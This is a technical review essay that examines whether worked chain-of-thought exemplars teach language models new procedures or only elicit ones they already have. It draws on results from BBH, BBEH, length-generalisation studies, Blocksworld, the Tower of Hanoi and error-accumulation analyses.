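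The gains of Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on code, fit this second explanation. With worked exemplars, it improved greatly on the algorithmic tasks but improved little or got worse on language tasks. The teaching account predicts this pattern because the exemplars contain complete methods only for the algorithmic tasks. The elicitation account also predicts it, given Sprague and colleagues' finding that written steps help most on mathematical and symbolic problems even when the prompt contains no exemplars.

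### Invalid reasoning on every BBH task

Wang and colleagues found that invalid rationales kept most of the benefit of valid ones, but critics objected that the study covered only a few fairly easy tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues responded by running the comparison on all of BBH. They could afford to test only one model, and chose Codex because it had done better on BBH than InstructGPT or PaLM 540B.

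They used three prompts for each task: answer-only, valid exemplars and invalid exemplars. For the invalid prompt, they rewrote the reasoning in the original exemplars to contain nonsensical or false steps but still reach the correct answer. They wrote each invalid exemplar once and didn't tune it. Codex produced an answer almost every time under all three prompts, so missing answers don't explain the differences in scores. Its answer-only and valid-exemplar scores closely matched the published ones, except on word sorting.

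Exemplars with valid reasoning had the highest average accuracy, those with invalid reasoning were close behind, and both beat answer-only prompting. No prompt was best on every task, and accuracy varied greatly between tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that worked exemplars help mainly because of something in the prompts other than valid reasoning.

Calling the invalid reasoning "completely illogical" is too strong. The invalid Boolean exemplar opens with the same sentences as the valid one, including the correct order of operations. It then goes wrong by claiming that English doesn't permit multiple negatives and that "not not True" therefore becomes "not True". It also correctly evaluates "not True" as False. Codex could have taken the rules from this exemplar and ignored the claim about English.

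Their date exemplar also keeps part of the method. Given that tomorrow is 11/12/2019, the invalid rationale gives today's date as 11/12/2018 and the date a year before today as 11/11/2018. The first date is wrong and the second doesn't follow from it, but the plan of finding today's date and then going back a year is sound.

The remark about English amounts to a rule that a model could follow, unlike the invalid steps in Wang's chocolate problem. Reducing any run of negatives to one gives the right answer when their number is odd, as in the exemplar, which has three, but the wrong answer when it is even. A model that had learned its procedure from this exemplar would therefore fail on a predictable set of questions. Checking for those errors would test the two accounts better than comparing average scores.

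The average can also hide a large effect on the algorithmic tasks, which matter most here. Suppose invalid exemplars lowered Codex's score by 10 points on each of the 11 algorithmic tasks and had no effect on the 12 language tasks, where reasoning had helped little. The overall average would fall by less than 5 points, and the two prompts would look nearly equivalent.

The experiment also did not test a prompt that asked for reasoning without exemplars. The valid and invalid Boolean exemplars both contain "Let's think step by step", a sentence that Kojima and colleagues found could produce much of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting on its own. Codex's score with that sentence and no exemplars would have shown whether the invalid exemplars improved the score any further.

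While preparing the prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues found errors in the original exemplars for at least three tasks, which the original team confirmed and corrected. In an arithmetic exemplar, −41 × −3 becomes −61 × −3, although the answer given, 123, is correct for −41 × −3. In a task about following directions, one position is given as (0, 7) instead of (0, 0). The third error is a misspelt name, "Vine" for "Vina". These flawed prompts had produced the published gains, so exemplars don't have to be perfect. But all three errors are slips in carrying out a method that is still easy to see.

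### Exemplars from the model itself

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *SELF-ICL*, removed the human-written exemplars. They gave text-davinci-003 a task description and a test question, and asked it to invent three new, diverse questions of the same kind. The model answered each invented question separately, then received its three questions and answers as exemplars, followed by the test question.

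They tested this on 23 multiple-choice BBH subtasks (5,511 questions in total), with and without written reasoning. They also tried three real BBH questions as exemplars, apparently with answers but no rationales. The table gives the averages and the results for four subtasks.

| Prompt | Average | Boolean expressions | Humorous names | Temporal sequences | Tracking seven objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
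| Answer only, no exemplars | 50.8 | 84.0 | 54.4 | 57.6 | 14.4 |
| Answer only, self-written exemplars | 53.9 | 87.2 | 66.4 | 35.6 | 18.4 |
| Answer only, real exemplars | 55.5 | 89.6 | 84.0 | 39.2 | 15.2 |
| Reasoning, no exemplars | 53.2 | 85.6 | 48.8 | 64.8 | 31.6 |
| Reasoning, self-written exemplars | 55.5 | 85.6 | 56.4 | 52.0 | 27.2 |

With answer-only prompting, real exemplars added 4.7 points on average and self-written ones added 3.1, about two thirds as much. As with analogical prompting, the self-written exemplars contained no method from outside the model, so most of the benefit must have come from something else, such as a clearer idea of the task or the layout.

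About half of the remaining gap comes from one subtask, Ruin Names, in which the model picks a humorous change to a name. Real examples raised its score there by 30 points, the largest gain on any task. Nobody could write out a step-by-step method for this task. The examples presumably showed the model what kind of joke the question writers had in mind, which is hard to guess from a description.

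The algorithmic subtasks give more support to elicitation. Text-davinci-003 got 84% of the Boolean expressions right with no exemplars and no written reasoning, so it hardly needed an exemplar to explain the order of operations. On the tracking task, guessing would score about 14% (one in seven), and the model did not do much better with either kind of answer-only exemplar. Asking for reasoning more than doubled its score. The model evidently had some method for tracking the objects and needed to write down the intermediate positions.

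Exemplars also lowered answer-only accuracy on temporal sequences, where the model works out when someone could have visited a place. The drop was 18 points with real exemplars and 22 with self-written ones.

When Chen and colleagues gave the self-written questions random answers, the exemplars still helped somewhat compared with using none. Self-written exemplars raised the answer-only average by only about one point with two other models, PaLM 2 and a later GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's accuracy on causal judgement, a yes-or-no task, fell from 42% to 12%. A score that far below chance suggests many replies were in the wrong format.

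These results don't show how much the handwritten BBH rationales add, because none of the prompts included them. The experiment also covers only multiple-choice questions, so it leaves out word sorting, bracket closing, object counting and multi-step arithmetic. These algorithmic tasks are among those where a worked procedure should help most.

### Worked exemplars by type of task

Hong and colleagues ran GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 on all 23 tasks with and without the original three exemplars. They also rewrote the rationales for the same questions so that each part began with its purpose, and turned some into Python programs. When a model replied with a program, they ran it and took the output as the answer.

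| Model | Exemplars | Language tasks | Algorithmic tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | none | 48.2 | 39.2 | 43.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | three original | 69.0 | 70.2 | 69.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | three rewritten | 72.1 | 94.3 | 82.7 |
| GPT-4 | none | 71.4 | 59.5 | 65.7 |
| GPT-4 | three original | 87.0 | 86.4 | 86.7 |
| GPT-4 | three rewritten | 86.7 | 97.0 | 91.6 |

The original exemplars raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores by 31 points on algorithmic tasks and 21 on language tasks. For GPT-4, the gains were 27 and 16. We would expect the extra 10 or 11 points on algorithmic tasks if the exemplars supplied useful methods, but writing out steps could also account for them.

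Some of the gain on both kinds of task may have come from scoring. In the tests without exemplars, the scoring program looked for the answer in a box, so a model that put it elsewhere would have lost the point. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) wrote their own BBH scoring program for *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* because existing ones extracted answers too poorly to measure performance without exemplars accurately.

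The rewritten exemplars barely changed the language scores but greatly raised the algorithmic ones. CodeLlama-7B, a small model trained on code, went from 33% to 81% on algorithmic tasks. Much of that gain probably came from letting a computer do the calculation. A program in an exemplar can also solve every question of its kind, so the model may only have to recognise that the program applies, copy it and change the input. In that case the prompt supplies the method and the computer carries it out.

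Kazemi and colleagues ran a later model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on BBH without exemplars, and it averaged 85.2%. Under the usual split, it averaged 91% on the algorithmic tasks and 80% on the language tasks. Its algorithmic scores included 97.6% on Boolean expressions, 99.6% on multi-step arithmetic and 100% on tracking shuffled objects. So this model already had most of the methods the exemplars contain, whatever they did for earlier models.

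Gemini's worst result, 42% on working out what a pronoun refers to, came partly from an unclear task. Given the sentence "Alex told us that they could not meet", Gemini answered that it was ambiguous because "they" could mean Alex or some other people. In several such cases, it gave the expected answer once the researchers told it to resolve the pronoun from context if possible. Kazemi and colleagues point out that BBH's makers designed it for use with exemplars, and that some tasks are slightly ambiguous without them. On those tasks, an exemplar can raise the score just by showing which reading the question writer intended.

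Gemini's training data may also have included BBH, whose questions and handwritten exemplars have been public since 2022. Akyürek and colleagues raise the same concern about the Llama model they tested. If a model learned a method from the exemplars during training, a later prompt without exemplars would elicit a method that the exemplars had taught.

### Training on the exemplars instead of only reading them

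Akyürek and colleagues compared in-context learning with test-time training, which briefly trains the model on the exemplars before it answers. They gave Llama 3.1 8B ten BBH questions with answers but no rationales. To make training problems, they removed one exemplar at a time and had the model predict its answer from the other nine, using 40 random orderings. They trained a small set of added weights separately for each task. The model then answered the test questions with all ten exemplars still in its prompt.

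The model's average score on Big-Bench Hard was 40.9% with no exemplars, 50.5% with ten in the prompt and 57.8% when it was also trained on those ten. Each figure is an average over five random choices of exemplars. The ten exemplars therefore contained useful information that the model hadn't picked up by reading them, so a low few-shot score doesn't show that a model can learn nothing more from its exemplars.

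When the researchers trained the model on single questions and answers, without other exemplars, it scored only 51.5%. So most of the gain depended on practice at using exemplars to answer another question of the same kind. That practice could have taught the model a new rule or made it better at applying one it knew, and the scores don't show which.

Closing brackets improved most, followed by humorous names, film recommendation and putting adjectives in the right order. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that training helps with tasks that have a regular structure or are unlike the model's earlier training data. Accuracy on Boolean expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. The researchers think this task needs step-by-step computation and was probably familiar from pretraining, so training on ten answers without worked steps could add little. The model had reached 85.7% with ten answers in the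 prompt and no procedure.

### What a BBH score supports

A standard BBH score measures how well a model solves problems after reading three worked solutions to problems of the same kind. It is a reasonable guide for users who can write such solutions, but the model's score when it is asked to reason without examples is a better guide for users who can't.

The rise in scores from answer-only prompting to worked exemplars measures neither latent ability nor teaching. Small models often fail a task even when the prompt shows them the method. In *Effectiveness of Chain-of-Thought in Distilling Reasoning Capability from Large Language Models*, Do, Doddipatla and Knill (2025) gave several models the standard three exemplars. Qwen-1.8B averaged 17.8% and Qwen-7B averaged 47.4%. On Boolean expressions, the smaller model scored 43.2%, which is worse than guessing, while the larger one scored 76.4%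 with the same rules and worked steps. On closing brackets, they scored 0% and 17.2%.

A high score on an algorithmic task is therefore good evidence that a model can carry out a procedure when it has one, but weaker evidence that it would have thought of the procedure. Language tasks raise a different concern, because the exemplars can't supply the knowledge needed but can clarify what counts as a correct answer. An average over all 23 tasks combines these cases, so there is good reason to report the two groups separately.

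### BIG-Bench Extra Hard

BBH no longer separates the best models, which were scoring above 90% by early 2025. Developers had stopped including it in their reports on new models, according to Kazemi and colleagues, who created BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) to replace it. BBEH replaces each of the 23 tasks with a harder counterpart. Its questions are about six times as long on average, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's replies were about seven times as long.

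BBEH has no worked exemplars. Each question ends with an instruction to think step by step and give the answer after a fixed phrase. Kazemi and colleagues often put into the question rules for doubtful cases that exemplars might once have shown. In a logic task, for instance, they specified when to answer "proved", "disproved" or "unknown". A BBEH score is therefore easier to interpret than a standard BBH score, because the model gets no help from a handwritten solution.

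BIG-Bench Extra Hard revised each Big-Bench Hard (BBH) task until two Google models both scored below 70%. The Boolean expressions task took several attempts. The first revision made the expressions much longer, but accuracy stayed high because the model wrote a line of Python that evaluated the whole expression. The prompt had not shown the model this method, which differs from the one in the BBH exemplars. A later revision replaced some of the True and False values with statements such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa". Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 97.6% on the old task and 27.0% on the new one, where guessing would give 20%.

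Several other tasks require the model to learn something from the question itself. One defines new arithmetic operations. For example, a >< b might mean a − b if a × b is positive, and a + b otherwise, so 4 >< −5 is −1. The model must evaluate long expressions that combine several of these operations. GPT-4o got 5.5% of these right, DeepSeek-R1 got 46.5%, and OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, got 73.0%. The training data can't have included these particular definitions, so o3-mini must have taken them from the prompt. It could still have learned in training how to apply a definition and work through an expression one step at a time.

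Inferring a rule from examples was harder. In another task, Kazemi and colleagues invented a variant of English for each question, with its own order of adjectives, and illustrated it with 50 to 250 sentences. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 94.8% on the BBH version, which uses ordinary English. On the new version, it scored 4.5% and o3-mini scored 32.0%. In one reply, o3-mini correctly worked out two parts of the new order, then joined them in a way the examples didn't support. Kazemi and colleagues think it fell back on the normal English order.

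They summarise the 23 tasks with an adjusted harmonic mean,

23 / Σ 1/(aᵢ + 1),

where aᵢ is the percentage correct on task i. A very low score on one task adds a large term to the sum and pulls the result down sharply. GPT-4o scored zero on two tasks, and those two account for more than half of its sum. The plain average over all questions is much higher for every model.

| Model | Harmonic mean | Plain average |
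|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 6.0 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.8 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.8 | 34.9 |
| o3-mini (high) | 44.8 | 54.2 |

Extracting answers from model output is still a problem. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* attributes most below-chance scores to models that ran out of room before they finished. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) reran the benchmark with its own prompt and could not extract an answer from 42.9% of Llama-3.1 8B's replies. The model was correct in 7.9% of single attempts, but it answered 21.0% of the questions correctly at least once in eight attempts. Small models are also weak in other ways. *ReSyn* (2026) trained a model with about 7 billion parameters to reach 14.3%. Before that training, the model scored lower than it would have by always giving the most common answer.

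For stronger models, *SUPERNOVA* (2026) and *Pinocchio* (2026) both report scores of about 50%, and *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) calls even the best scores modest. *SUPERNOVA* gives the 50% score for Gemini and OpenAI's o3. This is close to o3-mini's plain average from early 2025, so it probably understates what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

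## Whether a demonstrated algorithm carries over to longer and more general problems

A worked exemplar usually demonstrates a procedure that also applies to longer problems. For example, the rationale for adding two three-digit numbers covers three columns, but the same method works for thirty. A model that learned the method from the exemplar should be able to add longer numbers than any in the prompt, which researchers call length generalisation. If the model only copied the steps and changed the digits, it should fail once a problem needs more steps than the exemplar contains.

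The test can mislead in two ways. A model may solve long problems with a method from its training, even if the exemplars taught it nothing. It may also learn the method from the prompt and still fail, because a long problem gives it more chances to make a mistake.

### From two steps to four

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* already included such a test. In the last-letter task, the model joins the last letters of the words in a name, so "Lady Gaga" gives "ya". Every exemplar used a two-word name, and Wei and colleagues tested names of up to four words. In the coin-flip exemplars, two people each flip a coin or leave it alone, and the test problems had up to four people.

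PaLM 540B solved almost all the two-step problems when the exemplars included rationales. Accuracy on longer problems rose with model size but stayed lower than on two-step problems. Answer-only exemplars failed on both tasks. Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting helps large enough models generalise to longer problems.

Two extra steps is a small extension, and the result doesn't show that the exemplars supplied the method. Kojima and colleagues found that text-davinci-002 solved four-word problems more than half the time with no exemplars. Longer coin-flip problems also add little work, because the rationale only counts the flips and checks whether the number is odd.

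### Addition with every carry explained

Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, made the strongest early case that prompts can teach a procedure. They thought that ordinary rationales fail on long arithmetic because they leave the rule ambiguous. In 182 + 376, the right-hand column, 2 + 6, doesn't carry, and the next, 8 + 7, does. Someone who knows addition sees that a column carries when its sum exceeds 9, but the example also fits a rule that the second column always carries, or that a column carries when exactly one of its digits is odd.

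Their alternative, algorithmic prompting, writes out every operation. The rationale first lists the digits of each number and counts them, which fixes how many steps to take. Each step then takes the last remaining digit of each number and adds them to the carry. If the sum is s and its last digit is d, the model writes d into the answer, and the new carry is

(s − d) / 10.

In outline, the exemplar for 182 + 376 would run as follows.

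| Step | Digits still to add | Sum, including the carry | Answer so far | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 8, 2 and 3, 7, 6 | 2 + 6 + 0 = 8 | 8 | (8 − 8) / 10 = 0 |
| 2 | 1, 8 and 3, 7 | 8 + 7 + 0 = 15 | 58 | (15 − 5) / 10 = 1 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 | 558 | (5 − 5) / 10 = 0 |

Copying the remaining digits into every step makes the rationale long, but it lets the model always take the last digit in the list instead of finding, say, the seventh from the right.

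Zhou and colleagues gave Codex three such exemplars, with answers of up to five digits, and tested it on sums with answers of up to 19 digits. For longer sums, the working began to exceed the amount of text Codex could handle. They repeated the test with subtraction, multiplication and parity, which asks whether a list of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The table compares accuracy with that of the best alternative prompt they had for each task.

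| Task | Longest exemplar | Length tested | Algorithmic prompt | Best alternative | Errors reduced by about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 8 | 20 | 95.0% | 50.0% | 10 times |
| Addition | 5 | 19 | 90.5% | 9.5% | 9 times |
| Multiplication | 6 | 7 | 79.7% | 5.5% | 5 times |
| Subtraction | 5 | 14 | 65.6% | 16.7% | 2 times |

The addition result is hard to explain as copying, since the test sums had almost four times as many digits as the longest exemplar. The multiplication result is much weaker evidence of length generalisation, because its test problems were only one digit longer.

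The team also corrupted the exemplars by changing a digit in the column sums. Errors in a minority of the steps lowered accuracy slightly, but the same error in every step lowered it to nearly zero. Invalid rationales had lowered accuracy far less on GSM8K. Whenever Codex reached the right sum, all its intermediate steps were right too. So on this task, Codex was following the steps in the prompt.

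Codex had surely met column addition in training, though, and it used what it knew to interpret the exemplars. In a version with most of the natural language removed, the team replaced the labels "Len" and "Max" with "Str" and "Min", which programmers use for other operations, and accuracy fell significantly. But a prompt that explained addition in words, without exemplars, did worse as the numbers grew. The exemplars probably gave Codex a reliable way to arrange operations it could already do one at a time, which fits the view that exemplars show a model how to combine skills.

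Codex never got the sum of two digits wrong. Its most common error was in copying the remaining digits of the second number, which occurred in more than half of the questions it failed. Most errors came early in the working, when there was most to copy. If Codex had been unable to continue past the fifth column, its errors should have come later.

### One prompt, several algorithms

Zhou and colleagues' paper describes four stages, starting with teaching one algorithm as a skill. In the second, skill accumulation, a single prompt demonstrates several algorithms and the model has to choose the right one. With two addition and four subtraction exemplars together, Codex added almost as well as before. Removing the two addition exemplars made it worse at subtraction, but it recovered when the team replaced them with two more subtraction exemplars. Exemplars of a related method seem to have been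 about as useful as more exemplars of the same one.

In skill composition, a new algorithm builds on one already in the prompt. One prompt for Codex contained two exemplars of adding two numbers, one of adding three, and one that turned a multiplication into repeated addition, as in 3 × 7 = 7 + 7 + 7. Codex did far better with this prompt than with the multiplication exemplar alone. The comparison includes only problems whose full working fitted in the model's context.

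The last stage is to use an algorithm as a tool inside a larger problem. When the team wrote the addition steps into the rationales for word problems, Codex got worse at deciding what to add, an effect they call interference. They then used two copies of the model. One read the word problem and sent each addition problem to the other, which had the addition prompt.

On 50 word problems with large numbers, this raised accuracy from 27.4% to 55.8%. Codex did more of the additions correctly (98.4%, up from 61.9%) but set up fewer of the problems correctly (57.7%, down from 70.6%).

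### Stacks of blocks

The strongest case against teaching came two years later. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, used Blocksworld, a standard toy problem in automated planning. A hand moves one block at a time, and the task is to turn one arrangement of blocks into another. They wrote prompts that ranged from very general to very narrow:

- "Let's think step by step", which could go with any problem.
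- A progression proof, whose rationales explain why each move is legal and what it changes. It would suit any planning problem in the same formal language.
- A universal algorithm for Blocksworld, which puts every block on the table and then rebuilds the stacks from the bottom. It never takes more than twice as many moves as necessary.
- A stacking prompt, for problems where every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack.
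- A version of the stacking prompt in which the blocks always go up in alphabetical order.

They then compared most of these prompts on the stacking problems alone. These problems hardly need planning, since the model only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order given. The exemplars showed stacks of two and three blocks, and the 261 test problems had stacks of 3 to 20.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
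|---|---|---|---|
| No exemplars, answer only | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| No exemplars, "Let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| General exemplars, no rationales | 6.1 | 13.7 | 16.4 |
| Progression proof | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Universal algorithm | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Stacking exemplars, no rationales | 8.8 | 18.0 | 15.7 |
| Stacking prompt | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

GPT-4's accuracy rose from 3.8% to 59.3% with the stacking prompt but fell steeply as the stacks grew. Stechly and colleagues say that only the most specific prompt came close to this improvement. They conclude that models match patterns between the exemplars and the question instead of learning general procedures from the exemplars.

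The paper's table doesn't support the claim about specificity. The universal algorithm raised GPT-4's score to 51.3%, a gain 86% as large as the one from the stacking prompt. The figure for GPT-4-Turbo was 84%, and with Claude 3 Opus the universal algorithm beat the stacking prompt by almost 13 points. To use it, the models had to recognise that there was nothing to take apart and go straight to rebuilding. A model that has learned a general method should be able to apply it to a special case like this.

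The progression proof also serves as a control, because its rationales are long, correct and about the right kind of problem but leave out how to choose the next move. It barely helped GPT-4, and asking for reasoning barely helped either. Nearly all the benefit came from the two prompts that contained a procedure, whereas on GSM8K asking for reasoning had been enough for most of the gain.

Even the average of 59.3% implies some length generalisation, because GPT-4 must have built many stacks taller than any in its prompt. If the problems were spread evenly over the 18 heights, a model that could only build stacks of three would score less than 6%.

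Other results do favour Stechly and colleagues. When they tested each prompt on the full range of problems it was meant for, performance improved meaningfully only on the narrowest kinds of problem. The range for the universal algorithm included arrangements the model had to take apart first. So GPT-4 could use the general method when half of it was unnecessary, but not reliably when the problem required all of it.

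With the stacking prompt, voting for the most common of five plans lowered GPT-4-Turbo's score from 40.6% to 24.5% and raised Claude 3 Opus's by only 2 points. For most problems, all five plans were different, so the choice was usually random.

### Longer versions of the standard tasks

Stechly and colleagues also extended three tasks that earlier papers had used only at short lengths. Their coin-flip problems had up to 28 people and their last-letter problems up to 20 words. The arithmetic problems were nested expressions, such as 3 / (9 − (5 + 1)), with up to 29 operations and every intermediate result between 1 and 9. They added two variants of the last-letter task. One asks for the last vowel of each word, and the other, called Foom, asks for letter 1 of word 1, letter 2 of word 2 and so on. The scores are for GPT-4-Turbo, averaged over all lengths.

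| Task | Answer only, no exemplars | "Let's think step by step" | Exemplars with rationales | Exemplars with incorrect rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 56.4 | 95.7 | 98.9 | 96.8 |
| Last letters | 10.0 | 52.5 | 51.1 | 48.2 |
| Last vowels | 5.8 | – | 27.0 | – |
| Foom | 1.8 | – | 26.0 | – |
| Arithmetic | 24.1 | 56.1 | 50.4 | – |
| Arithmetic, told that results have one digit | 45.6 | 42.8 | 69.3 | – |

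The coin-flip prompt still worked on problems much longer than its exemplars. GPT-4-Turbo made no mistakes with up to four people, and its accuracy stayed above 90% until there were 31. On last-letter and arithmetic problems, accuracy fell quickly as the problems got longer.

For the coin-flip, last-letter and ordinary arithmetic problems, the averages suggest elicitation more than a failure of teaching. A one-sentence prompt worked about as well as worked solutions, and incorrect rationales lowered scores by only 2 or 3 points. GPT-4-Turbo evidently already had its own methods for these tasks, so the drop in scores on longer problems is weak evidence about whether it could learn a method from a prompt. The Foom task is a better test of teaching because few people can have written about it, and exemplars raised the score from 1.8% to 26%. But without a score for "Let's think step by step"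 on this task, we can't tell how much of that gain came simply from having the model reason.

On long last-letter problems, the wrong answers usually contained the right letters in the wrong order or number. Stechly and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the exemplars changed only the style of the answer. But a model that knew the method and lost its place in a list of 15 words would make the same mistakes.

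### How small errors add up

Suppose a model has learned a procedure perfectly and carries out each step correctly with probability p. If the steps are independent and it never repairs a mistake, its chance of getting through t steps is

pᵗ.

A model that knows a procedure but executes each step correctly 98% of the time completes 20 steps without error about 67% of the time, 50 steps 36% of the time and 100 steps 13% of the time. A decline in accuracy on longer problems is therefore not enough to show that the exemplars failed to teach the procedure.

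Stechly and colleagues anticipated this reply and tried to rule it out. They tested five models on all 118 one-digit calculations that have a one-digit result, and every model got every one right. They argued that errors therefore couldn't be accumulating, and that the models must have failed to learn the algorithm.

The accumulation argument leaves out most of what a step involves. To simplify a nested expression, a model has to find the innermost brackets, do the calculation, and copy the rest of the expression exactly. The 118 problems test only the calculation. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, Codex also did every one-digit sum correctly, but it still failed on some long additions because it miscopied the digits it hadn't used yet. A fair test of the argument would measure how often the models got a whole step right in the middle of a long expression.

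### Supplying the whole plan

A cleaner way to study execution is to give the model the plan and the knowledge it needs, so that it has nothing to learn. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, supplied the knowledge as a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. The user supplies the plan by naming a word in each turn, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

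From the formula above, they worked out how long a task a model can complete with success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

A model that gets 98% of steps right can complete a task of about 34 steps half the time. At 99% accuracy per step, the length rises to 69 steps, and at 99.9% to 693. A difference in accuracy that would hardly show on a test of single steps can therefore let a model finish tasks ten or twenty times as long.

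Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first word. But when they had to reply without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, so the decline was steeper than a constant error rate would produce. To find out why, the team varied the number of wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. When the record contained more errors, even very large models made more new ones.

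Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest it is related to in-context learning. A model tends to continue the pattern in its context, so its own wrong answers act like bad exemplars. Qwen3 models trained to reason before replying didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier total was wrong.

Written reasoning also greatly increased how many words a model could handle in one turn. Without it, even the largest models tested couldn't reliably add up more than six. Among models that reasoned first, Gemini 2.5 Pro could handle 120 words with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. A sum is an easy case because the model can add the numbers in any order. A procedure in which every step needs the previous result could be harder.

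Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, tested models on prompts that list every step of a procedure, such as S₃ = S₁ + S₂ followed by S₄ = S₃ − S₂, and give two starting numbers. Across 15 open-weight models, average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. It also fell by 24 points when a step could use results from up to seven steps back instead of only the most recent ones. The prompt contained the whole procedure at every length, so the models had nothing to generalise, and the decline can't be a failure to learn.

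Errors accumulating at a constant rate don't explain these figures either. At a constant error rate, 63% at 5 steps would mean each step is right about 91% of the time, and almost no model would finish 95 steps. An average over strong and weak models will fall more slowly, because the weak ones fail early and the strong ones keep going.

Models also failed in ways other than miscalculating. The share of replies with a readable answer fell by 25 points between the shortest and longest procedures, and models increasingly wrote out fewer steps than the prompt listed. Some problems were also badly suited to mental arithmetic, since repeated multiplication produced numbers with more than 190 digits. Accuracy was 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. The study didn't include commercial frontier models, so it probably understates what the best systems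 can do.

### The Tower of Hanoi

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles that they could make longer at will (*The Illusion of Thinking*, 2025). One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a pile of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

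On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but the reasoning models' accuracy collapsed at around eight. Shojaee and colleagues then added pseudocode for the standard solution to the prompt. To move n disks, it first moves the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, then moves the largest, then puts the others on top of it. The models did no better and failed at about the same number of disks. The researchers concluded that reasoning models are limited in carrying out logical steps as well as in finding a solution.

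This is weak evidence against teaching, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and the models probably knew the method already. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they mostly wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm figures. If a model can write the algorithm unaided, including it in the prompt adds nothing, so both accounts predict no improvement.

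Shojaee and colleagues replied to a similar objection by pointing to Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which red and blue pieces in a row have to change places. The algorithm didn't help there either. But the pseudocode for this puzzle describes a search in which the model tries every possible move and backtracks when stuck, so the model still has to find the solution. A list of rules for choosing each move would have been a fairer test of execution.

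The critics also dispute that the models were trying to execute the algorithm. Lawsen cites a model's reply that it would stop listing moves "to avoid making this too long". The blogger Sean Goedecke argues that past eight or nine disks, models decide there are too many moves to work through and start looking for a shortcut. Shojaee and colleagues' own data partly fit this, because beyond a certain size the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles got harder.

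The token limit doesn't explain the collapse, since 64,000 tokens, at about ten per move, are enough for 12 disks. Shojaee and colleagues add that the first wrong move usually came at around move 100 of the 1,023 that ten disks require. When they set DeepSeek-R1 to always choose the most probable token, it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size, so random sampling wasn't the cause.

Neither observation rules out accumulated errors. A model that gets 1% of moves wrong will make its first mistake at around move 100 on average, however long the puzzle is. A model that always picks the most probable token can still pick a wrong one. But with a constant 1% error rate, a model would solve only 73% of five-disk puzzles, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. A constant rate also can't explain why that model sometimes got past move 100 with ten disks and failed before move 50 with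 twelve. Something about the larger puzzles made each move less reliable, whether a longer context or a change of approach.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed how much depends on the arrangement. They solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. Each move was a separate call to a model that saw only what it needed for that step. The system sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of every other, and threw out replies with warning signs such as a faulty format. If a model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right one with probability

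1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ).

At 99% accuracy per step, a lead of three votes would give about a 34% chance of completing all the moves, and a lead of four about 99%. Relatively small models without special training in reasoning were good enough. The models could therefore choose the next move correctly in every position that came up. They had lacked a way to do this a million times in a row, but here people had divided up the task and a program passed the results along.

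### Telling a failure to learn from a failure to execute

The most direct test is to start the model in the middle of a long problem. Suppose the exemplars show stacks of three blocks and the goal is a stack of twelve. The model is given a position with the first seven blocks already in place and asked for the next move. If it usually picks the eighth block, it has the procedure, and its failures on the whole problem come from errors in executing it. If it often picks the wrong block, it has not generalized the procedure past the third block.

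*LEAD* (2026) uses a related set-up for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. In one condition, it gives the model only the current position and asks for one move and the resulting position. This separates choosing a wrong move from choosing the right move but recording its effect wrongly. The distinction also matters for exemplars, because a wrong choice could mean that the model misunderstood the method, while a wrong record is more likely to be a slip.

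Other comparisons can support the result.

| Change to the test | If the model didn't learn the procedure | If it learned it but executes it badly |
|---|---|---|
| Start from a correct position halfway through | The next step is often wrong | The next step is usually right |
| Write out every step of the long problem in the prompt | Accuracy rises a lot | Accuracy changes little |
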